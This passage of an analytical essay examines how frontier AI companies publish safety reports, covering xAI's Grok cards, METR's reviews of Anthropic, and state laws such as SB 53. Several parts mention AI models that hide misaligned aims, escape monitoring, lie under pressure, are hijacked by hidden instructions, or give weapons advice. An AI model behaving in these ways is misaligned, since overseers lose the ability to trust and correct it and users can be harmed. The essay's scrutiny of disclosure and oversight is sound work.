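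Other companies' reports have changed too. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison on a personal website, contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4 card, which relied on vivid examples of risks and accounts of how the company had reduced them, with the cards for Claude 4 and Meta's later model Muse Spark. The newer documents are much more explicit about thresholds, outside evaluations and the steps that lead to a release. If that is right, Meta has moved a long way from its Llama 4 card. (Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro was spread across a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods, so a reader who found only the card could have underestimated how much Google had published.)

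Companies have also loosened some of the rules that give the reports meaning. Axios reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A report that places a model below a threshold is reassuring only if the threshold is sensible and the company will act when a model crosses it. So to answer the fifth question properly, a company should also explain any change to its thresholds since the last report. Anthropic did this in an August 2026 report, which has separate sections on its new thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons.

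### Full reports with weak evidence

That document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), runs to 186 pages and answers all five questions at length. Anthropic set out its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, with a section on limitations and a review written by its own model, Claude. It also included damaging facts, including an eleven-month gap in its safeguards that The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

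METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and found the evidence weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

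Anthropic's argument for its third claim was well organised but fragile. The company concluded that a model was "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. It gave four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it had trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Each argument alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

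Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that each would miss a misaligned model one time in three. If the misses are unrelated, all four would fail together about once in 81 cases. But a model that was good at hiding its aims might defeat several of the arguments at once, because it would have looked harmless in earlier versions as well as in the latest tests. In the worst case, the four together would be no better than one. (These figures are only an illustration; Anthropic did not put its argument in this form.)

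METR's second review concerned the risks from AI that automates AI research. For this one, Anthropic gave the evaluators a private version of the report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

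METR could identify the weak steps in Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written the argument down. A reviewer of the Llama 4 card could have said only that the evidence was missing, which is a shorter criticism and a less interesting news story. If journalists and campaigners treat the harshest detailed review as a sign of the worst company, they will give companies a reason to publish less.

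### What a company may leave out

Even the best report leaves things out, sometimes for good reason. A company may need to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon, or explain how a filter failed only after fixing it, if at all. Test questions also become less useful once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. For a similar reason, Google keeps some of its test prompts even from the team that builds the model.

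Trade secrets are a weaker excuse in most of these disputes. A company may reasonably want to hide how it trained a model or what data it bought, but it seldom needs to reveal either to say that it tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons and found little cause for concern. Wang and colleagues accept that security may justify not disclosing some practices, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

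The five questions help readers tell justified withholding from omission. A company can nearly always name the dangers it tested for, identify the testers, and state whether the model crossed a threshold. Detailed methods and full results are more sensitive, so a summary of them may be the most it can safely publish. In its May card, Google reported that some of Gemini's answers about weapons were more precise and "potentially actionable" than before, but that the model could not get a user through all the key steps. Google was justified in withholding the answers themselves because readers still get the finding.

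Meta's silence on weapons is harder to justify in this way. An attacker would have learned nothing about how to build a weapon from a one-sentence conclusion like the one Meta gave on cyberattacks. The risk in publishing is that a bad result would show criminals which model to use, but a bad result would also give the public an even stronger interest in knowing why the company released the model.

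In the main disputes of 2025, Google and OpenAI defended their missing reports by pointing to the kind of model or the stage of its release. Neither argued that publishing the results would be dangerous or would expose commercial secrets. Meta gave no reason in the Llama 4 card for leaving out its results on weapons. The case for secrecy is good in general, but it does little to excuse these gaps.

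Removing material from a report can mislead readers even when each deletion is reasonable. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which included examples the company had removed from the public one. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for removing them, especially if they showed how to escape the monitoring. But people who read only the public version got too favourable an impression of the monitoring and had no way to correct it.

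One solution is to let an outsider read the full text and tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR (2026) disclosed that when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company showed it five passages that were not in the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This tells readers who trust METR whether the public text is a fair guide to the whole, without revealing any secrets.

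The value of such a statement depends on who controls it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, given how critical the review was. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may never hear about the ones it blocks. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

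## Industry custom and its breach: Grok 4 and its successors

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it published no safety report, so readers lacked even a thin one to question. Researchers at two rival companies accused xAI of breaking with industry practice. The accusation against Google had depended on the wording of a pledge. Industry practice is unwritten, so whether xAI broke with it depends on what other companies had been doing and whether they believed they ought to do it.

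### The launch and the complaints

On Tuesday 8 July, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later apologised. It presented Grok 4 late on Wednesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). Musk and his team did not mention the posts in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Earlier that day, Musk had attributed the error to Grok being "too eager to please".

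Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had not wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* reports that Barak called the affair "completely irresponsible". Barak pointed out that xAI had published no system card and nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. He also said Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

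Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". He also wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards, in remarks quoted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Willison (2025), an independent software developer, complained that Grok 4 "isn't even accompanied by a model card" and argued that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on its models.

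The antisemitic posts drew more attention to the missing report, but a report on Grok 4 could not have prevented them. They came from an earlier model, and xAI blamed them on instructions in the chatbot's prompt, which a company can change the day after it publishes a safety report. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety in general. If Bicking was right, a good report might have exposed the weakness, because developers can test how a model responds to hostile instructions.

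### xAI's answer and the late card

xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. The main public defence came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. He wrote that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. This answered the suspicion that xAI had not tested the model and left alone the complaint that it had not published anything.

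xAI was more open about faults that users had found. Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and sometimes answered with the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI explained both problems, changed the prompts and posted the details on GitHub. It also publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, which are among the minimum that outside evaluators say they need. But xAI described both faults only after the public had encountered them, and anyone could have found the first by asking the model its surname.

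xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It was therefore out nine days before the UK parliamentarians' letter to Google, if the date is right. The card has seven pages before its references, and its most important finding concerns biology, which xAI called "the area of highest concern". On a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, the version of Grok 4 for developers scored 47%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On a test of solving practical problems in virology, it scored 60% and the experts 22.1%. xAI said it had installed filters against help with biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk to be low.

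The public used Grok 4 for six weeks before learning from its model card that it beat experts on two tests relevant to biological weapons. xAI may have had its filters in place from the first day, but it did not say when it added them or ran the tests. The card therefore neither confirms nor refutes Marks's suspicion that the company had done nothing to assess safety before the launch.

The card is also a poor guide to how Grok 4 behaved in July. xAI reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its test set, and credited much of this to a refusal policy in the system prompt. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August. If so, the near-zero figures are for a safer product than the one Barak had complained about, and both the figures and his account of its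 advice on chemical weapons could be accurate.

### Whether there was a custom to break

A custom requires more than a habit. Companies have to follow the practice regularly, and they have to regard a departure from it as wrong. (International lawyers apply a similar pair of tests when they decide whether the habits of states have become law.)

By July 2025, the industry's record of safety reporting was inconsistent. OpenAI had published some system cards on the day of release, including the one for GPT-4.5, but others came up to three months late and GPT-4.1 had none. Google had also published late or not at all, and Meta had left its weapons-related test results out of the Llama 4 model card.

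Barak also named DeepSeek among the companies that follow the custom. This was his weakest example, because the Future of Life Institute found that the company had disclosed nothing about weapons risks for its R1 model. Barak conceded that R1 was easy to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards, and said only that a jailbreak was at least sometimes necessary.

This record supports a loose custom in which leading companies publish some account of their safety testing for their most powerful models, usually within three months of release. Nolan similarly wrote that most companies had provided "some public safety information" for such models. The record doesn't support a custom of publishing on the day of release or of publishing results on weapons.

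A week after Grok 4's launch, it was too early to say by that looser standard that xAI had broken the custom with this model alone, since OpenAI had taken far longer to publish its report on GPT-4o. The stronger evidence was that xAI had never published a safety report for any model, including Grok 3, which had been in use since early in the year. It also had not said that one was coming, whereas Google and OpenAI had at least told readers to expect their late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research.

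The companies that broke the custom provide most of the better evidence for a shared belief that breaking it was wrong. Google explained its departure by saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI explained its own by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither would have needed an exception if it had felt free to publish nothing, so both accepted that the rule applied to fully released frontier models, and Grok 4 was plainly one. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, which list public reporting among current best practices. This weakens any argument that, as a newcomer, it had never agreed to its rivals' habits.

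Not everyone who worried about AI shared this belief. In an online discussion of Grok 4, one participant argued that AI companies' safety frameworks and test results tell the public little, and that some are closer to propaganda. The participant thought that publishing nothing was better than publishing something misleading, and that a company's position on regulation mattered more than its model cards. Another replied that a company's silence about why its best model is safe is a bad sign of its ability and willingness to do safety work. The first participant still thought that companies should keep their promises, and accepted that xAI had broken its February promise to update its safety policy within three months.

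The custom existed but was weak, and Marks overstated how well other companies followed it. xAI stood out because it had neither published a report nor offered an excuse.

### Criticism from competitors

Barak and Marks both worked for companies that would gain if customers lost confidence in Grok. Barak's position was especially awkward, given OpenAI's own conduct over GPT-4.1 three months earlier. (In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's new safety law with another model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune (2026).)

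A motive is a good reason to distrust claims that only the speaker can check. Anyone could check the central claim here, that xAI had published no safety report, by looking for one. Anyone with access to the chatbot could also test Barak's claim about dangerous advice, and Al-Sibai mentions an anonymous tester who concluded that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails". Willison, who had no competing model to sell, also complained about the missing card.

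Marks also addressed the charge of hypocrisy. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their safety reporting, but said that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented what they found, whereas "xAI does not". The acknowledgement makes him more credible on documentation, but it doesn't support his claim about testing, which he could not have verified from outside and which Hendrycks denied. His criticism would have been easier to defend if he had said that nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company had done any testing.

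Competitors do have one advantage as critics, because a researcher who has helped to test a model can judge whether a company had time to write up its results. But competitors who are also customers may not always be free to speak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Grok's developer was leasing computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

### A safety policy broken within days

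At Seoul, xAI had promised to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. In its 10 February draft, xAI (2025) said the policy would apply only to future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The update is dated 20 August, the same date as the Grok 4 card and more than three months after that deadline.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Testers ask a question in a situation where lying would help the model, then ask for its belief in a neutral setting. They count a lie when the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently. Grok 4 had scored 43%, which was below the MASK limit.

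xAI's next model exceeded the limit. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the programming model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model on 28 August, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, eight days after the date on the policy. In the card, xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention that it was over the limit. xAI said that people would use the model for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

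Stein-Perlman pointed out that the limit in xAI's policy had no exception for a model's purpose, though the argument would be reasonable under a different policy. xAI also wrote in the same model card that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, which undermines the excuse. Stein-Perlman told The Information, which reported the breach in late September, that it was concerning to see xAI violate the policy and try "to do so quietly".

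The breach probably did not put anyone in much danger. Stein-Perlman himself thought the threshold was close to meaningless, because MASK has little to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and a model could pass while being unsafe in every way that matters. The breach matters more as evidence about the company, which had chosen a limit that was easy to meet and exceeded it within days.

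It also shows how a safety report helps critics check a company's conduct. In July they could say only that xAI had published nothing, but by September they could compare numbers from two of its documents and show that it had broken a rule. xAI did not respond publicly, at least at first. When Stein-Perlman republished his post on AI Lab Watch, the site where he tracks companies' safety practices, he wrote that xAI had not replied.

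The policy contained no firm commitment to future reports, so under its terms xAI could go back to publishing nothing. xAI wrote that it "may publish" certain kinds of information, including benchmark results for new major releases, and that it might redact this information.

### The releases that followed

It did not go back. xAI published cards for most of the models that followed, some on time and some late. (The company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, after its acquisition by Musk's rocket company SpaceX.)

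| Model | Public release | Date of first known card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | Little or none |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Little or none |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.3 | By mid-May 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
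| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, by the date on the card |

The dates in the third column are xAI's own. The first three cards, including xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), are marked "last updated", so there may have been earlier versions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a date without that label. Going by these dates, xAI published its model cards on time for the rest of 2025, then took longer to publish one for Grok 4.20 than it had for Grok 4.

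Grok 4.20 raises the same question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because xAI called the February release a beta. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available through Google from 14 April, a week after the card, so a defender could say that the report came early. But in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the company wrote that the model was already "publicly available through our consumer web and mobile apps". If a model counts as released once the public can use it, the report was seven weeks late. (Whether such a delay breaks California law is a separate question.)

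No dated xAI safety report for Grok 4.3 has come to light, which is weak evidence that none exists. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* described the model as xAI's latest flagship, and by 15 May xAI was redirecting requests for the original Grok 4 to it.

The trade site Forkast accused SpaceXAI of releasing both of its summer 2026 models without cards. This was true of the first, Grok 4.5, on launch day. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) dates the launch to 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model launched without a model card, system card or safety benchmarks. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after the launch, which fits Park's account.

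The accusation that Grok 4.6 was released without a model card looks wrong, and at worst the card was a few days late. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the release to 12 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called it the second release in a row without a card, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the launch date on its cover. The surviving copy is a revision of 17 August, so the cover date alone doesn't prove that the public could read the card on launch day. But the revision lists corrections to results on hacking, self-harm and honesty, which shows that an earlier version existed.

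### What the later cards contain

Successive model cards let readers compare a company's models, and xAI's show worse results on two safety tests. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model during a task, attackers succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, 26.9% against Grok Code Fast 1 and 33% against Grok 4.20. On AgentHarm, which measures how often a model goes along with malicious tasks, the rate rose from 14% to 17% and then 30%. Some of the increase may come from changes in how xAI ran the tests. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI printed Grok 4's scores beside the new ones for honesty and flattery, where the model had mostly improved, but not for these two tests, so readers have to open the older card to see the decline. The Grok 4.5 card has no results for either test.

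The honesty test changed too. In August 2025, deployment required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. The July 2026 revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.67% on a version that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, and describes the figure as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new scoring may well be fairer, but it means the 0.67% cannot be compared with Grok 4's 43%.

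SpaceXAI wrote that the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful. More than half of the revised card covers coding, engineering, office work and similar abilities. The safety pages include test results, such as scores on virology and on refusing requests about weapons, and are far better than nothing, which is what the company published when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. However, SpaceXAI called the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold, and named no outside safety testers.

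SpaceXAI had been slow to publish system cards, but it relied on its rivals' cards to correct a misleading chart in its own. The first version compared models on CyberGym, a test of attacking known software flaws. It gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero, because the Anthropic model had refused the tasks. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a figure measured without safeguards, and added two models that scored higher than Grok. It took its rivals' figures from system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI had published.

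### Whether the criticism changed anything

Public criticism is the only penalty for breaking an industry custom, and the timing of xAI's model cards suggests that it had some effect. The company had published none before July 2025. It published its first within six weeks of the complaints and has published them fairly regularly since.

But xAI had other reasons to act. Its updated safety policy was already overdue. European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and xAI noted in the Grok 4 card that its tests covered the versions on sale in the EU. It issued a new framework, xAI (2025), on 31 December, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. xAI (2026) revised that framework on 30 June, a week before Grok 4.5, and used the EU's code of practice to explain some of the framework's terms. Given these laws, xAI might have published much the same documents even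 if no one had criticized it.

Criticism seems to have had less effect on how promptly xAI published its model cards. The longest known delay, for Grok 4.20, came seven months after Barak and Marks complained, when xAI already had a format and several finished examples to copy.

Customers may have more influence than rival researchers. SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for programmers and businesses. Soon after the launch, Osmani, a software engineer who praised the model's performance, wrote that some users would not adopt it because of concerns about governance, and asked the company to publish its safeguards. Such complaints cost the company sales, and the next model card had the same date as the model.

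## When publishing becomes a legal duty

Until 2026, an American company that released a model without a safety report risked bad publicity and perhaps the loss of a few customers. California's SB 53 added a legal penalty when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a report at release and also requires large developers to follow their own safety policies. Critics could therefore accuse a company of breaking the law by violating its policies, even if it had published a long report on time. Within six weeks, a watchdog group made that accusation against OpenAI.

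### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first took up a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which dealt mainly with how companies build and release models and only in small part with publishing. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack.

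Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in their June 2025 report they favoured a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. On 9 July, the day xAI launched Grok 4, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill along those lines. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

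The act opens with legislative findings similar to the critics' complaint. Legislators wrote that the major developers had made it best practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Legislators adopted these findings within months of the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but the findings name no company, so they don't prove that either release changed anyone's vote.

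SB 53 kept the earlier bill's disclosure requirement but dropped most of its other provisions. It does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

### What SB 53 requires at release

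Every company that has trained a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is closer to the model card of 2018 than to a modern system card, and covers the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Their reports must also summarise:

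- the assessments of catastrophic risk they made under their safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else they did to fulfil the framework

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A company may disclose all of this in an ordinary system card.

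These rules would have settled several 2025 disputes, at least for models above the threshold. If Meta's framework covered its weapons tests, the company could not have published a Llama 4 card that described them but left out the results. Google would have had to state on 25 March 2025 whether outsiders had assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's 42-day delay over Grok 4 would clearly have violated the rules.

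Under SB 53, Google's defence that an experimental release doesn't count would have been weaker, though it would have had some basis in the law's text. A company deploys a model under the law when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google did want feedback, but it would have struggled to persuade a court that evaluation was its primary purpose when it gave its best model to everyone with the app and then sold access to it.

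The law lets a large developer decide which tests to run, how detailed a summary has to be, and what score is too dangerous. The developer has to write a framework that covers these matters, publish it and comply with it. It can change the framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it has implemented the framework. That ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the duty to comply has no such exemption.

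Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, for violations such as failing to publish a framework, make the required disclosures or report a serious incident. A developer that breaks its own framework also commits a violation. Since a developer counts as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that follows the law probably worries more about a public finding that it broke its own safety rules than about the fine.

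Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can bring their own cases, but customers, competitors and campaign groups can only publish a complaint and hope the attorney general takes it up.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill that would have barred releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, is closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days to report most incidents.

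Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could find that a company had left a bad result out of its report, which readers might never suspect.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, or in other ways. Meta declined to sign. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn more than California's public does, but the European public is entitled to less than California's.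 The maximum fine is much larger than California's, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The case against compulsion

These laws place a modest direct burden on the companies they mainly target. Steptoe notes that developers need public notices and procedures for handling incidents, whatever they decide about risk assessment. But large developers already had system cards and safety frameworks, and some wanted more regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53.

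A more serious worry is that companies will promise less once their promises are binding. Under SB 53, a company takes on a duty if it writes "we will pause development if a model reaches this level", but almost none if it writes "we may consider further measures". Company frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The law gives lawyers a reason to keep that wording.

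SB 53 does make it harder to weaken a policy quietly, because a company has to publish its reasons for the change, and critics can then judge them. The same study found that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without change logs and reasons.

Companies also object to following different rules in each state. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists compliance dates from January 2026 to 2028 for California's recent AI laws alone. States do differ in some ways, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents and the audits in Illinois. But the main requirement, a published framework, is similar enough that one document can satisfy several governments. OpenAI wrote one framework of about 20 pages to meet both California's law and the EU's code.

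A federal law could remove the remaining differences between state laws while still requiring disclosure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into national law. The objection to state-by-state rules therefore concerns which government should require reports, and doesn't justify leaving them voluntary.

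xAI made the most fundamental objections, in a lawsuit against a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

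xAI's first argument was about property. The US constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI.

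Sokhansanj also gives the best reply, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries under AB 2013. If the state accepts those, xAI would have to show why a similar summary would destroy its secrets but not theirs. xAI's argument is weaker still against SB 53, which applies to new releases and lets companies redact trade secrets. Companies must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing those secrets. The exception protects legitimate secrets, but it also gives companies another way to publish a thin report.

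xAI's other argument was that California was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Courts usually allow governments to require businesses to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information, under a Supreme Court precedent called *Zauderer*. xAI wanted the courts to confine *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also argued that the law's exemptions for uses such as national defence made it a regulation of content, and that concerns about biased AI had partly motivated it, which made the subject controversial.

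Sokhansanj considers the argument about exemptions weak because the exemptions depend on a system's purpose and favour no viewpoint. The law also doesn't require companies to report on bias. If courts narrowed *Zauderer* as xAI asked, they would endanger disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection as well as SB 53 and RAISE. The Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the doctrine in a case about warnings on cigarette packets.

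Courts may still find safety reports harder to classify than training data, because the reports mix facts, such as the virology test score xAI reported for Grok 4, with opinions on fiercely disputed subjects, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social network, against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories like hate speech. The court considered those reports more than plain commercial facts. SB 53 is easier to defend on this point because each developer chooses its own thresholds and explains them in its own words, though that freedom also makes the law weak as safety regulation.

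### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

Critics of GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 had complained that no report existed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a detailed system card. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research, names outside testers, and records that the American and British government institutes had early access. It also discloses that the British institute, UK AISI, needed only about ten hours of manual work to find a general way around a safeguard. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained about what the card revealed.

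Its argument went from the law to OpenAI's policy, and from the policy to the model:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework.
2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model rated "High" for cybersecurity is in large-scale use inside the company.
3. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity.
4. OpenAI did not have the required safeguards in place.
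5. OpenAI therefore broke its framework, and with it the law.

The safeguards in step 2 are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages research. They are separate from the filters OpenAI described at length, which stop customers from misusing a model.

OpenAI could do little about step 3. It wrote that it had no definitive proof that the model reached the High level, but could not rule this out and was taking precautions. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. It completed 80% of the scenarios in one test, a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI called the release its first High launch in cybersecurity and said it had activated "the associated safeguards".

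OpenAI also came close to conceding step 4. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

The dispute was therefore about step 2. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber rating triggered the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the model had not shown such autonomy and the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

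Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before applying it.

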